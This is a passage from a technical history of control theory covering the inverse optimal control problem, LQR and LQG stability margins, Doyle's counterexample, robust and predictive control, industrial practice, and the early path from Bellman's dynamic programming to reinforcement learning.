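So far the designer has chosen a cost and calculated the control law from it. An engineer who inherits a working regulator already has the law and may ask whether it minimizes any cost. At RAND, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) posed this question in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control* and answered it in some simple cases. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, called it the inverse problem of optimal control theory and defined it as finding all the costs that a given control law minimizes. He solved it for a linear plant with constant coefficients and a single control, assuming that the law is linear and constant, the controller can measure every state variable, and the cost is quadratic with constant weights.

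Kalman granted that the choice of a cost is often arbitrary. According to Obermayer and Muckler's 1965 study for NASA, *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, he still hoped to find properties that all optimal laws share, and to separate the laws that are optimal in some sense from those that are not. That hope makes sense only if some laws are not optimal for any allowed cost, and whether such laws exist depends on which costs the engineer allows.

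### Gains that no standard cost explains

The self-heating reactor obeys $dx/dt = x + u$, and the law $u = -Kx$ stabilizes it whenever $K$ is above 1. Take the standard cost rate $qx^2 + u^2$, where $q$ can't be negative. The Riccati equation for a long run was $q + 2P - P^2 = 0$, and the best gain $K$ equals $P$. Reading it backwards gives the weight that a known gain implies:

$$q = K^2 - 2K.$$

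A gain of 3 implies a weight of 3 and a gain of 4 implies a weight of 8, but a gain of 1.5 implies a weight of −0.75. Every gain between 1 and 2 stabilizes the reactor, but none of them is optimal for any standard cost.

The totals over a long run show why. The table gives them as multiples of the squared starting error.

| Gain | Total squared error | Total squared control | Implied weight on $x^2$ |
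|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 2 | 3.13 | −0.94 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 2.25 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 2.67 | 8 |

A gain of 1.5 starts with less cooling than a gain of 2, but the error lasts longer, so it ends up using more control and leaving more error. No weighting of the two can therefore favour it. A gain of 3 uses the same total control as a gain of 1.5 and leaves a quarter of the error. A gain of exactly 2 is the borderline case, which minimizes the control alone among the controls that bring the error to zero.

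The gap exists because the reactor is unstable. For a plant $dx/dt = -ax + u$ with feedback gain $K$, Obermayer and Muckler found an implied weight of $K(K+2a)$. A room that returns to its setpoint by itself has a positive $a$, so the weight is positive for every positive gain, and each such gain is optimal for some standard cost.

An engineer could accept the negative weight. The law $u = -1.5x$ minimizes $u^2 - 0.75x^2$ among all controls that bring the error to zero. Without that restriction the cost has no minimum, just as the room's cost has none when its sign is reversed. The engineer has to require the return to the setpoint separately, and the cost only selects among the controls that achieve it.

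Kreindler and Jameson, two engineers at the Grumman aircraft company, treated costs with negative state weights in a 1973 paper on the inverse problem. With several controls, even negative weights don't cover every law. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator*, restate the conditions on the matrix of gains, one of which is that its product with the plant's input matrix must have a full set of real eigenvectors. Consider two rooms with separate heaters, so that $dx_1/dt = u_1$ and $dx_2/dt = u_2$, under the law

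$$u_1 = -x_1 - x_2, \qquad u_2 = x_1 - x_2.$$

The sum of the squared errors shrinks steadily, but the state spirals in to zero on a graph of one error against the other. This law fails the test. If the cost contains no products of state and control, the optimal law for these rooms moves the state downhill on the value function, a quadratic surface, and such a path can't circle the bottom.

### The return difference

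Kalman's answer for plants with any number of state variables uses the same cut in the feedback loop as Nyquist's stability test. The engineer sends a sine wave of amplitude one into the plant as its control signal, and the return difference is that wave minus the wave the controller returns.

A very slow wave is almost a constant input to the reactor. A constant input of 1 balances the reaction at $x = -1$, and the controller multiplies this by $-K$ and returns $K$. The return difference is therefore $1-K$, which has size 2 when $K$ is 3 and 0.5 when $K$ is 1.5. Engineers calculate the return difference instead of measuring it because the reactor wouldn't stay at that balance with the loop cut.

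Kalman's central result, Theorem 6 of his paper, is that a stable control law is optimal if and only if the size of its return difference is at least one at every frequency. For the reactor, at a frequency of $\omega$ radians per minute,

$$|\text{return difference}|^2 = 1 + \frac{K^2 - 2K}{1+\omega^2}.$$

The numerator is the implied weight on $x^2$, and $1/(1+\omega^2)$ is the squared amplitude of the temperature's response to a unit sine wave. The return difference is below one at every frequency if the weight is negative, and at no frequency otherwise.

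With more state variables, the excess over one is still the state cost of the plant's response to a unit sine wave, divided by the weight on control. With a standard cost, this can't be negative, which proves one half of the theorem. For the other half, if the excess is never negative, it always equals the squared response of some weighted sum of the state variables. The law then minimizes a cost that penalizes the square of that sum.

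The unit mass on a frictionless track makes a good example. Let the force be $u = -\beta y - \alpha v$, so that the controller acts as a spring of stiffness $\beta$ and a damper of strength $\alpha$. Then

$$|\text{return difference}|^2 = 1 + \frac{\alpha^2 - 2\beta}{\omega^2} + \frac{\beta^2}{\omega^4}.$$

A unit sine force of frequency $\omega$ produces a position amplitude of $1/\omega^2$ and a velocity amplitude of $1/\omega$. The implied weights are therefore $\beta^2$ on squared position and $\alpha^2 - 2\beta$ on squared velocity. The velocity term dominates at high frequencies, so the law meets Kalman's conditions only if $\alpha^2 \ge 2\beta$, a damping ratio of at least 0.707. The ratio of 0.5 that minimizes Hall's integral of squared error is too low, while the ratio near 0.7 that most engineers preferred is almost exactly on the boundary. *Optimal Linear Systems*, a later paper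 from Harvard, notes that Kalman's conditions partly confirmed engineering practice.

Kalman valued the theorem as a link to the older view that feedback is for reducing the effect of component variations. Suppose the operator adds a constant signal to hold the reactor a few degrees above its usual temperature, and the heater then loses 1 per cent of its power. With a gain of 3, the temperature difference changes by about 0.5 per cent. With a gain of 1.5 it changes by about 2 per cent, more than the 1 per cent by which the balance point would move without feedback. In each case the change is 1 per cent divided by the size of the return difference. A law optimal for a standard cost therefore never makes such variations matter more than they would without feedback, and it also has large stability margins.

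### More costs, more optimal laws

Squares are only one choice. *Optimal Linear Systems* replaces the squared control with a higher even power. For the reactor, let the cost rate be $qx^4 + u^4$. Trying a value function of the form $Px^4$ leads again to a law $u = -Kx$, but now

$$q = K^3(3K - 4).$$

The weight on $x^4$ is negative only for gains below 4/3, so the gain of 1.5 is optimal for the cost $1.69x^4 + u^4$. A fourth power penalizes the peak of the control more heavily than a square does, which favours a regulator that starts gently. For a power of $n$, the threshold is $n/(n-1)$, so a gain of 1.1 requires a twelfth power, and any gain above 1 is optimal for a high enough power.

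Kalman's condition requires the plot of the returned signal to stay outside a disk that touches zero and has a diameter of 2. Higher powers shrink this disk towards a diameter of 1, which lowers the minimum damping ratio for the mass from 0.707 towards 0.5. With several state variables, however, avoiding the disk isn't enough to make a law optimal, and most costs of this kind lead to nonlinear laws. The penalties on state and control also have to change together. For controllable linear plants, Yokoyama (1969) found in *The Inverse Problem of the Optimal Regulator* that a linear law with a quadratic penalty on control can minimize a non-negative cost only if the penalty on the state is quadratic too.

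Kreindler and Jameson (1972) showed in *Optimality of linear control systems* that if the cost may include a product of state and control, every linear law without internal dynamics is optimal for some quadratic cost. If the cost may also contain derivatives of the control, the result extends to smooth linear controllers with internal dynamics, including regulators with integral action.

It takes one line to see why the result is cheap. Let the cost rate be

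$$(u + Kx)^2 = u^2 + 2Kxu + K^2x^2.$$

A cost that penalizes departures from the law $u = -Kx$ is never negative, and the law makes it zero at every moment, whatever $K$ is. The law therefore minimizes this cost even with a gain of 0.5, which lets the reactor run away, or a gain of −1, which makes the controller heat the reactor when it is too hot. An engineer has to know the law before writing down the cost.

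If the engineer also requires the error to die away, minimizing the cost no longer returns a gain that makes the error grow. Zanon and Bemporad (2020) warn about this in *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality*. For the reactor, minimizing $(u+0.5x)^2$ with that requirement gives a gain of 1.5 instead of the 0.5 the engineer asked for, so the error shrinks at half its size per minute instead of growing at that rate.

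Zanon and Bemporad also proved something with more content. For every linear law that stabilizes its plant, there is a quadratic cost, usually with products of state and control, that is positive unless the state and the control are both zero. For the reactor the cost is easy to find:

$$\left(\frac{dx}{dt}\right)^2 + (K-1)^2x^2.$$

For a gain of 1.5, the cost is the squared rate of temperature change plus a quarter of the squared error. Substituting $x+u$ for $dx/dt$ and expanding produces the product term. An operator worried that rapid heating could crack the vessel might choose such a cost without having heard of the inverse problem. No such cost leads to a law that lets the reactor run away, because the total would be infinite. So a linear law minimizes some cost of this kind exactly when it is stable.

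Engineers have used both results. Grimble (1979), in *Optimal control of linear systems with crossproduct weighting*, recommended a product term because it allows the return difference to fall below one, giving the designer a wider range of responses. Zanon and Bemporad wanted to add limits to linear controllers that already worked well. They used model predictive control, in which a computer plans several steps ahead at each measurement, subject to the limits, and carries out the first step. This method needs a cost, so they built one that reproduces the existing law when the limits don't restrict the plan.

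### Many costs for one law

Zanon and Bemporad had infinitely many costs to choose from for each law, and they picked the one that caused the smallest numerical errors. Scaling all the weights together accounts for some of the surplus, but there is a less trivial reason for it. These three costs all give the reactor a gain of 3:

$$3x^2 + u^2, \qquad 4x^2 + \left(\frac{dx}{dt}\right)^2, \qquad (u+3x)^2.$$

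The cost with the rate of change equals $3x^2+u^2$ plus the rate of change of $x^2$. Over a run that ends at the setpoint, this extra term adds up to minus the squared starting error whatever the controller does, so it changes the total cost but not the best action. The cost $(u+3x)^2$, the square from Kalman's rewriting, equals $3x^2+u^2$ plus three times the same term. Casti (1980), in *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory*, used dynamic programming to work out when two costs, quadratic or not, lead to the same control law.

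If the cost can't include the product of state and control, a plant with one state variable has only one quadratic cost for a given control law, apart from scale. With two state variables, several costs can give the same law. For the mass on the track, position times velocity is half the rate of change of the squared position, so changing the weight on that product doesn't affect the law. Obermayer and Muckler met this problem when they tried to calculate costs from gains. A plant with $n$ state variables and one control has only $n$ gains, too few to determine all the weights, so they set the weights on products of different state variables to zero.

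The choice of cost matters when conditions change. If the reactor's chemistry shifts to $dx/dt = 2x + u$ and the engineer recalculates the control law, the cost $3x^2+u^2$ gives the earlier gain of 4.65, the cost on the rate of change gives 4, and $(u+3x)^2$ still gives 3. Nobody could have predicted from the original regulator's behaviour which gain its designer would choose. AI researchers ran into the same ambiguity when they began inferring rewards from behaviour.

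A run of fixed length gives more information about the cost, because the best gain near the end depends on it. With the cost $3x^2 + u^2$, the gain falls to 0 at the finish. With the cost on the rate of change, it falls to 1, which holds the temperature still, and with $(u+3x)^2$ it stays at 3 throughout. Cao and colleagues use changing gains to recover the weights on several controls when the weights on the state are already known. The recovered weights are unique exactly when no fixed combination of the controls stays at zero through the whole run. The gains alone don't determine the scale of the cost.

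### Is every regulator an optimizer?

The results with product terms invite an argument of this form:

1. Every regulator follows a control law.
2. For every control law there is a cost that the law minimizes.
3. Whatever minimizes a cost is an optimizer.
4. So every regulator is an optimizer.

It is a weak assumption that every regulator follows a law, meaning that the state determines its action, provided that the state is complete. A thermostat that turns the furnace on at 68°F and off at 72°F leaves it as it is at 70°F, so temperature alone doesn't determine whether the furnace is on. The thermostat follows a law if the state also includes whether the furnace is already burning. A regulator with integral action does too, once the state includes the accumulated error.

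The argument assumes that every control law minimizes some cost, and whether that is true depends on which costs are allowed. If any cost is allowed, every law minimizes one. A thermostat, for example, is optimal if the cost is one unit whenever the furnace departs from the thermostat's rule. A miswired thermostat that heats a hot room is optimal if the cost penalizes departures from its own rule, and a broken heater that never comes on minimizes the cost of heating. Obermayer and Muckler had already pointed out in 1965 that a suitable cost can make even an unstable system "optimum".

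| Costs allowed | Reactor gains that are optimal | What optimality implies |
|---|---|---|
| Any cost | Every gain | Nothing |
| Quadratic with products, positive away from the setpoint | Above 1 | The regulator is stable |
| Fourth powers, separate weights | 4/3 or more | Stability with some margin |
| Squares, separate weights | 2 or more | Stability and a return difference of at least one |
| $3x^2 + u^2$ | 3 | The gain itself |

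A defender of the argument can count only sensible costs, but engineers disagree on which costs are sensible. *Inverse Optimal Feedback and Gain Margins for Unicycle Stabilization* (2025) calls a cost meaningful if it is zero when the vehicle is at its goal with the controls at rest, and positive otherwise. By that test, every gain that stabilizes the reactor minimizes a meaningful cost. *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (2018) admits only costs without products of state and control, on the ground that these mean more in practice. Under that restriction, gains between 1 and 2 minimize no admissible cost. The ban on products is hard to defend as a general rule, since the cost on the reactor's rate of temperature change includes such a product and is sensible. But without the ban, calling a linear regulator an optimizer means only that it is stable.

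Designers can also construct a meaningful cost to fit a control law. In the unicycle example, they start from a function that proves stability and derive the steering and speed from it. The penalty on the vehicle's position then equals, at every point, the penalty on the controls that the law applies there. The penalty on forward speed grows without limit close to the goal, to match a law that slows the vehicle as it approaches. *Set Invariance with Probability One for Controlled Diffusion* (2025) also designs the controller first, to keep a randomly disturbed plant inside a permitted region, and then constructs a problem for which that controller uses the least effort. *Contractor-Expander and Universal Inverse Optimal Positive Nonlinear Control* (2026) extends Kalman's form of feedback to plants whose control must stay positive, and designs the penalty on control along with the law.

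The costs are still useful, because a positive cost comes with a proof of stability and gives model predictive control a function to minimize. But these results weaken the inference from minimizing a cost to being an optimizer. A law that minimizes one cost minimizes many, so its behaviour can't settle which of them is the regulator's goal. In these designs, the cost also played no part in producing the law.

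The argument works no better as a hypothesis about people. Engineers in the 1950s often described a pilot tracking a target as a controller that optimized some internal criterion. Obermayer and Muckler tested this by taking published linear models of human trackers, leaving out the reaction delay, and calculating the weights that each model implied. In all eight cases based on one investigator's data, at least one weight was negative, as if the operator preferred larger errors of that kind.

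Obermayer and Muckler did not conclude from the negative weights that the operators weren't optimizing. The operators might have been minimizing the absolute error instead of its square, or responding to a rate of change that the fitted models left out. In one case, adding a moderate response to a missing variable made the weights positive. Obermayer and Muckler reasonably called their data inconclusive, because they had few subjects and simple models. But even with better data, negative weights could only have counted against the class of costs they had assumed, because a different class could always fit the same behaviour.

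## What did engineers gain and lose by stating goals as costs?

A cost function let engineers use one procedure to design controllers for plants with many inputs and outputs. Kwakernaak and Sivan write in *Linear Optimal Control Systems* (1972) that the older theory essentially covered only plants with one input, one output and properties that stay the same over time. They still thought the older theory had "sensible and useful goals", and wrote their textbook to reconcile the two approaches.

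### One procedure for many inputs

When a plant has several inputs, someone has to decide how to divide the work among them. Suppose the simplified room has two heaters, and the second is four times as expensive to use. With continuous heating, the error obeys $dx/dt = u_1 + u_2$, and the cost rate is $x^2 + u_1^2 + 4u_2^2$. The Riccati equation reduces to $1.25P^2 = 1$, so $P = 0.894$ and

$$u_1 = -0.894\,x, \qquad u_2 = -0.224\,x.$$

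The first heater does 80 per cent of the work. The designer set only the prices, and the division followed from them.

The cost also makes the trade-off between error and effort explicit. With a single heater and a gain of $K$, the total squared error is $1/(2K)$ times the squared starting error, and the total squared heating is $K/2$ times the squared starting error. Halving one therefore doubles the other, and the ratio of their weights in the cost determines the best $K$.

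In *The Discrete Time Linear-Quadratic-Gaussian Stochastic Control Problem*, Athans (1972), a control theorist at MIT, explains the whole design process to economists in three steps. First, the designer treats the model as exact and finds the plant's ideal path and the inputs that produce it. This usually means minimizing a cost, which need not be quadratic, with a version of Pontryagin's principle for plants that change in discrete time steps. Second, the designer builds a device that estimates the plant's state from imperfect measurements. Third, the designer adds a feedback law that corrects the planned inputs whenever the estimated state departs from the ideal path. The quadratic cost is used in this third step to penalize both the departures and the corrections.

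Athans would have preferred to solve the whole problem at once by dynamic programming, but the curse of dimensionality put that beyond any computer he could foresee. His procedure needed only modest computers, and the designer could calculate all the gains before the plant ran. That suited aerospace, where many controllers were still analogue devices. The hard part was describing the plant and its requirements mathematically. Athans thought this was one reason most of the successes had been in aerospace, because the motion of an aircraft is simple and well understood compared with that of a chemical plant or an economy.

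### Choosing the weights

Designers often start with Bryson's rule, named after the American engineer Arthur Bryson. They divide each squared variable by the square of its largest acceptable value, so an error or a control at its limit adds 1 to the cost rate.

The electric motor from earlier has speed errors of up to 100 radians per second and a limit of 3 volts. Bryson's rule gives a cost rate of $(x/100)^2 + (u/3)^2$. Multiplying by 10,000 gives a weight of 1,111 on the squared voltage, close to the 1,000 that Kwakernaak and Sivan reached by trying several values. The resulting gain is 0.027, so the largest expected error produces 2.7 volts.

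Bryson's rule works less well for the self-heating reactor. Suppose the operator can accept errors of 2 degrees and can cool by at most 6 degrees a minute. The rule gives a cost rate proportional to $9x^2 + u^2$, and the gain is 4.16. An error of 2 degrees then requires 8.3 degrees of cooling a minute, which is more than the plant can deliver. The designer can lower the weight from 9 to 3, which reduces the gain to 3 and the cooling to exactly 6. But under Bryson's rule, a weight of 3 corresponds to an acceptable error of 3.5 degrees, not the 2 degrees the operator specified.

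The weights in the cost thus became tuning parameters. According to Athans, designers usually chose them from experience and repeated simulation, and had no generally agreed method. A designer who wants a faster response can raise the weight on error even if error matters no more to them than before.

Athans also gave a justification for the quadratic cost that depends little on the designer's preferences. The linear model is accurate only near the ideal path, and the terms it omits grow roughly with the squares of the departures from that path and of the control corrections. Minimizing those squares therefore keeps the plant where the model is accurate. On this view, the weights should reflect how sharply the plant's true equations curve, and the designer's aims belong in the first step, when a cost is used to select the ideal path.

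### When the controller can't read the state

Few plants have an accurate sensor for every state variable that the LQR law uses. The Kalman filter estimates these variables from the model and past measurements. Bernhard and Deschamps note that economists today remember Kalman mainly for this filter.

Suppose random draughts change the temperature of the simplified room by about 1 degree an hour, and the thermometer is also wrong by about 1 degree. Each hour the filter predicts the temperature from its last estimate and the heating the controller ordered, then moves the prediction part of the way towards the new reading. If the last estimate was 1 degree below target and the controller added 0.62 degrees, the prediction is −0.38. If the thermometer then reads −1.38, which is 1 degree below the prediction, the filter lowers the prediction by 62 per cent of that difference, and the new estimate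 is −1.

The fraction depends on how much the designer trusts the prediction and the thermometer. If the average squared error is $M$ for the prediction and 1 for the thermometer, the best fraction is $M/(M+1)$. The squared error left after the correction has the same value, and the next hour's draught adds 1 to it, so in the long run

$$M = \frac{M}{M+1} + 1, \qquad M^2 = M + 1.$$

This equation also gave the room's value function, and its solution is again 1.618. Kalman's regulator and his filter both lead to Riccati equations, so one program can solve either. The filter's estimate is the best possible if the errors follow a bell curve, and otherwise the best that a linear formula can give.

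The controller then multiplies the estimate by the old gain of 0.618, as though it were the true temperature. No other use of the readings gives a lower average cost. That cost is 2.24 an hour, compared with 1.62 with a perfect thermometer and 2.62 if the controller applied the same gain to the raw readings.

Economists call this certainty equivalence. Herbert Simon proved a version of it in 1956, showing that planners who minimize a quadratic cost can act as if uncertain future quantities were certain to equal their expected values. Control engineers call their version the separation theorem because the designer can calculate the filter and the feedback gain independently. Athans considered the two results essentially the same.

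The separation works because the filter's prediction accounts for the controller's heating commands. Extra heating can't make the estimate better or worse, so experimenting has no benefit. Bellman and Kalaba's learning controllers are different because their actions can affect what they learn.

The quadratic cost matters too, because with other costs the best action can depend on the uncertainty as well as the estimate. Suppose the temperature estimate is equally likely to be 1 degree too high or 1 degree too low, and the cost ignores heating. With a squared error, the controller should aim exactly at the setpoint. If each degree too cold is instead penalized nine times as heavily as each degree too warm, it should aim 1 degree high, so that the room is either at the setpoint or 2 degrees too warm.

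Because the theory gives the cost of uncertainty, the designer can decide how much to spend on sensors. Halving the thermometer's typical error reduces the squared error of the room temperature estimate by two thirds, but lowers the total cost only from 2.24 to 1.83. Even a perfect thermometer would still leave the 1.62 due to the draughts. Athans warned that buying twice the accuracy might improve control by only a few per cent.

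A control problem with a linear plant, quadratic cost and Gaussian (bell-curve) noise is called LQG. Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Control System Design*, give the resulting controller, which has as many internal variables as the model has state variables. Athans objected to how many companies had used the separation theorem, which lets the filter and the feedback law be calculated separately. One team designed the filter, another designed the feedback law, and a supervisor combined them, with unsuccessful results. The design choices behind the two calculations were still linked, because designers used both the noise figures and the cost weights to allow for errors in the linear model.

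### The missing stability margin

Howard Rosenbrock and Peter McMorran, at Manchester, argued in *Good, bad, or optimal?* (1971) that quadratic optimal control of an industrial plant near its steady state is usually not feasible, and that it can have serious defects even where it is feasible. They also complained that the theory did not address an essential requirement, that the plant stay safely stable when the gains of its loops change in any combination.

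A spinning satellite shows why combinations matter. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be its unwanted rotation rates about two axes, with

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = 10x_2 + u_1, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = -10x_1 + u_2.$$

An engineer might cancel the coupling with $u_1 = -x_1 - 10x_2$ and $u_2 = 10x_1 - x_2$, so that each rotation dies away independently of the other. The satellite then stays stable if only one thruster is off, whether it is stronger than expected by any amount or has lost almost all its strength. But if the first is 20 per cent too strong and the second 20 per cent too weak, the rotations grow by a factor of about 2.7 every second, an instability that testing one loop at a time would miss.

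Critics also objected that optimal control leaves no room for engineering judgement, because once the plant, the cost and the permitted controls are fixed, the rest is mathematics. *Optimal control for state-space models*, a textbook chapter, answers that if an optimal controller is unsatisfactory, the model is inadequate or the cost leaves something out. Including everything could make the problem impossibly complicated, so the designer needs judgement to decide what to leave out. This is correct, but a designer may discover what the cost left out only when the controller fails.

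By the mid-1970s some controllers designed by minimizing a cost had failed, at least in design studies. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, describe a classified study in which an LQG controller made a Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. A study of the F-8C Crusader aircraft recommended "common sense pragmatic techniques" to modify designs based on pure theory. Safonov and Fan blame inadequate attention to stability margins, which had been central to the older theory that most doctoral students in control no longer studied.

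Isaac Horowitz had continued to raise the older concern about model accuracy. He pointed out that the accuracy of the plant model limits what feedback can achieve, so a theory that starts from an accurate model assumes away the main difficulty. In 1975 he and Uri Shaked argued that transfer functions, an older method that describes a plant by its response to sine waves, were superior to state methods. But the older approach had a similar weakness. Engineers who extended it to several loops still usually designed one loop at a time and, according to Safonov and Fan, ignored simultaneous changes in several loops.

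The LQR tolerates changes in input strength better than its critics expected. In 1975 P. K. Wong, a master's student supervised by Athans, proved that the system stays stable when each input loses up to half its strength or gains any amount, even if all of them change at once. The result requires that the controller read every state variable and that the cost weight each control separately. For the satellite, the cost $x_1^2 + x_2^2 + u_1^2 + u_2^2$ gives the law $u_1 = -x_1$, $u_2 = -x_2$, which leaves the coupling in place and keeps the system stable however strong or weak the two thrusters are.

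For a single input, the guarantee holds because an optimal law's return difference, the gap between a unit sine wave sent into the loop and the wave that returns, is never smaller than one. If an actuator is $k$ times as strong as modeled, the loop becomes unstable only if the returned wave calculated from the model equals $1/k$ at some frequency. For any $k$ above one half, $1/k$ is less than one unit away from 1, so the returned wave can't equal it. Safonov and Athans (1977) extended the guarantee to phase shifts of up to 60 degrees in every input.

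A phase margin of 60 degrees can still allow only a very short delay. With a gain of 3, the reactor has a phase margin of 71 degrees and becomes unstable if the controller acts more than 26 seconds late. Raising the weight on error to 840 gives a gain of 30, which increases the phase margin to 88 degrees but reduces the delay the reactor can tolerate to 3 seconds.

### Doyle's counterexample

These guarantees assume that the controller measures the state directly. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978), whose entire abstract is "There are none," showed that the guarantees no longer hold when a Kalman filter estimates the state instead.

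His plant has two state variables and one sensor, which reads the first of them with some noise:

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = x_2 + u + w.$$

The same random disturbance $w$ enters both equations. The cost rate is $q(x_1+x_2)^2 + u^2$, and $\sigma$ is the strength of the disturbance relative to the sensor noise. Doyle showed that the loop is unstable if the real actuator is stronger than in the model by a fraction greater than $1/(fd)$, where $f = 2+\sqrt{4+q}$ and $d = 2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}$. The table compares this limit with that of the LQR for the same plant, where the controller measures both variables.

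| $q$ and $\sigma$ | Unstable with the filter if the actuator is stronger by | Range of actuator strength the LQR tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% | 47% to any strength |
| 60 | 1% | 20% to any strength |
| 1,020 | 0.09% | 6% to any strength |

Raising the weight on error makes the LQR more tolerant but the controller with the filter less so. Even when $q$ and $\sigma$ are both close to zero, the limit with the filter is only 6.25 per cent.

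The filter predicts the effect of each control action from the actuator strength in the model. If the real actuator is stronger, every action moves the plant further than the filter predicts, so the estimation error depends on the control. Estimation and control are then no longer separate, and a stable filter and a stable feedback law can together make an unstable loop.

Doyle noted that the margins shrink when the designer lowers the weight on control or raises the assumed disturbance, although engineers had often done both to make a design less sensitive. Athans had reported that raising the assumed disturbance helped filters that tracked re-entry vehicles. He warned that this method might not carry over to control, but he also expected the extra feedback loops to make a controller less sensitive than its filter. Doyle's example shows that a designer can't rely on the loops to do so.

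The example rules out only a general guarantee. Many LQG controllers have adequate margins, and Doyle concluded that designers have to test each one, as users of the older methods always had. He also suggested adding fictitious disturbances to the filter's model. For his plant with $q = 1$, if the designer models the disturbance as entering only alongside the control, with a strength of a million, the loop tolerates about a sixfold increase in the actuator's strength. The resulting controller is optimal for the fictitious disturbance, but it is much safer than the one that is optimal for the real disturbance.

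### Putting model error into the objective

Robust control includes the model's possible errors in the problem statement. Suppose the designer of the reactor's controller knows only that the heating and cooling unit delivers between 20 and 180 per cent of its rated power. In the worst case, the error obeys $dx/dt = x - 0.2Kx$, so the gain $K$ has to exceed 5. The designer can still minimize a cost, but only among gains above 5.

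This protection raises the total cost when the model is right. With the cost $3x^2 + u^2$, a gain of 5 gives a total of 3.5 times the squared starting error, compared with 3 times for the optimal gain of 3. If the unit delivers only 40 per cent of its power, however, the total is 14 times the squared starting error with a gain of 5 and 30 times with a gain of 3.

With several state variables, a designer can't work out the worst case so easily. Engineers instead treat the uncertain part as a separate component that may amplify a signal by at most some factor $\delta$. By the small-gain theorem, the loop is stable if the rest of it, from that component's output back to its input, amplifies signals by less than $1/\delta$ at every frequency. For the reactor, $\delta$ is 0.8 and the rest amplifies by at most $K/(K-1)$, so the gain $K$ must again be above 5.

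In 1981 George Zames proposed choosing the controller that minimizes the largest amplification of disturbances at any frequency, an approach now called H-infinity control. LQG minimizes an average over all frequencies, so a controller can score well even if the amplification is dangerously high at one of them.

The same problem can be stated as a game against the disturbance. In the room with continuous heating, let $dx/dt = u + w$, and suppose an opponent chooses $w$ to make the total of

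$$x^2 + u^2 - \gamma^2 w^2$$

as large as possible, while the controller tries to make it small. The number $\gamma$ sets how much the opponent pays for a disturbance. The best gain is $1/\sqrt{1-1/\gamma^2}$. It is 1.15 at $\gamma = 2$ and 1.67 at $\gamma = 1.25$, compared with 1 when there is no opponent. At $\gamma = 1$ there is no solution, because no controller can guarantee that much protection. Safonov and Fan trace this version to a paper by J. Medanic in 1967, nearly a decade before most control theorists took up the subject.

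A robust controller is still the solution to an optimization problem, so its quality still depends on how well the designer states that problem. The designer now has to specify how wrong the model could be. An estimate that is too low gives false security, and one that is too high wastes effort or leaves the problem without a solution.

### Optimizing while the plant runs

Model predictive control, the method that Zanon and Bemporad used to add limits to existing controllers, was developed in the oil and chemical industries in the 1970s. At every reading, the computer plans a new series of control actions within the limits and carries out only the first. The LQR's designer finishes optimizing before the plant starts, but a model predictive controller minimizes its cost function while the plant runs.

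Suppose a room's heater can raise the temperature by at most 1 degree an hour, and the room must never be more than half a degree below its setpoint. A cold front is forecast to cool the room by 3 degrees during the third hour. An ordinary proportional regulator does nothing until the cold arrives, and the room ends that hour 3 degrees too cold. The predictive controller, with the cost $x^2 + u^2$, plans to heat the room by 0.5 degrees in the first hour and 1 degree in each of the next two. The room is 1.5 degrees too warm when the front arrives and half a degree too cold an hour later, the most allowed.

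If an unexpected draught removes 0.2 degrees in the first hour, no plan can meet the temperature limit, because even with full heating the room will end up 0.7 degrees below its setpoint. Designers therefore often replace a temperature limit with a steep penalty for crossing it, so that the computer can always find a plan. They can't do the same with the heater's limit, because the heater physically can't exceed it.

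Predictive control's first action is the same as the LQR's when no constraint affects the plan and the terminal cost equals the LQR's value function. Predictive control also shares the LQG controller's weakness. Most proofs of its stability assume that the state is known exactly, but using an estimator can remove the stability margins, as it did in Doyle's plant.

### What industry uses

Most industrial regulators still work without an explicit cost. In 2002 Lane Desborough and Randy Miller of Honeywell reported on more than 11,000 controllers in refineries, chemical plants and paper mills. They found that 97 per cent of the regulatory controllers used PID, which adds corrections proportional to the error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. An engineer or an automatic tuning routine sets the gain for each correction.

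In 2017 Tariq Samad reported on a survey of an industry committee of the International Federation of Automatic Control. All 23 respondents said that PID had a high impact in industry, 78 per cent said the same of model predictive control, and only 13 per cent said so of robust control. The survey was small and measured expert opinion, whereas Desborough and Miller counted controllers. But both surveys suggest that most of the theory developed since 1960 did not displace the setpoint regulator.

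In a refinery, predictive control and PID usually work together. Every minute or so, the predictive controller calculates new setpoints for dozens of flows, pressures and temperatures, accounting for the limits and how these variables affect one another. PID controllers then hold the plant at those setpoints until the next calculation.

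## How did the cost function become the goal of an AI agent?

Most factories kept the setpoint regulator, but artificial intelligence researchers used the accumulated cost to define a machine's goal. This took about thirty years, partly because Bellman's method needs a complete model of the plant before the machine starts, while a learning machine has to find out what its actions do by trying them.

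### From Bellman to Q-learning

In 1957 Bellman described the Markov decision process, which has a set of states and a list of actions for each. The present state and action alone determine the probabilities of the next state and the payoff. In 1960 Ronald Howard published policy iteration, a fast way to solve such a process. Like Bellman's approximation in policy space, it puts the cost of an existing rule into the recursion to find a better one, but the designer calculates the exact long-run cost of each new rule before the next improvement.

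In the simplified room, starting from a gain of 0.5, one round of Howard's method gives a gain of 0.625 and a cost of $1.6182x^2$. The next round gives a gain of 0.618, which is optimal to three decimal places. If there are finitely many states and actions, there are also finitely many rules. Each round either improves the rule or shows that it is already optimal, so the method must eventually stop.

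In the 1970s Paul Werbos proposed replacing Bellman's table with an adjustable formula. A program would tune the formula until its value for each state matched the payoff plus its value for the next state. By 1987, according to a 1990 paper by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, Werbos was arguing for AI systems that approximate dynamic programming.

Sutton and his colleague Andrew Barto started from animal psychology. Edward Thorndike had proposed in 1911 that an animal tends to repeat actions that bring it satisfaction. In 1983 Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson published a program that learned by trial and error to balance a pole on a moving cart. An engineer would normally treat upright as the setpoint and feed back the pole's angle. This program also read the angle, but it received a training signal only when the pole fell too far or the cart hit the end of the track.

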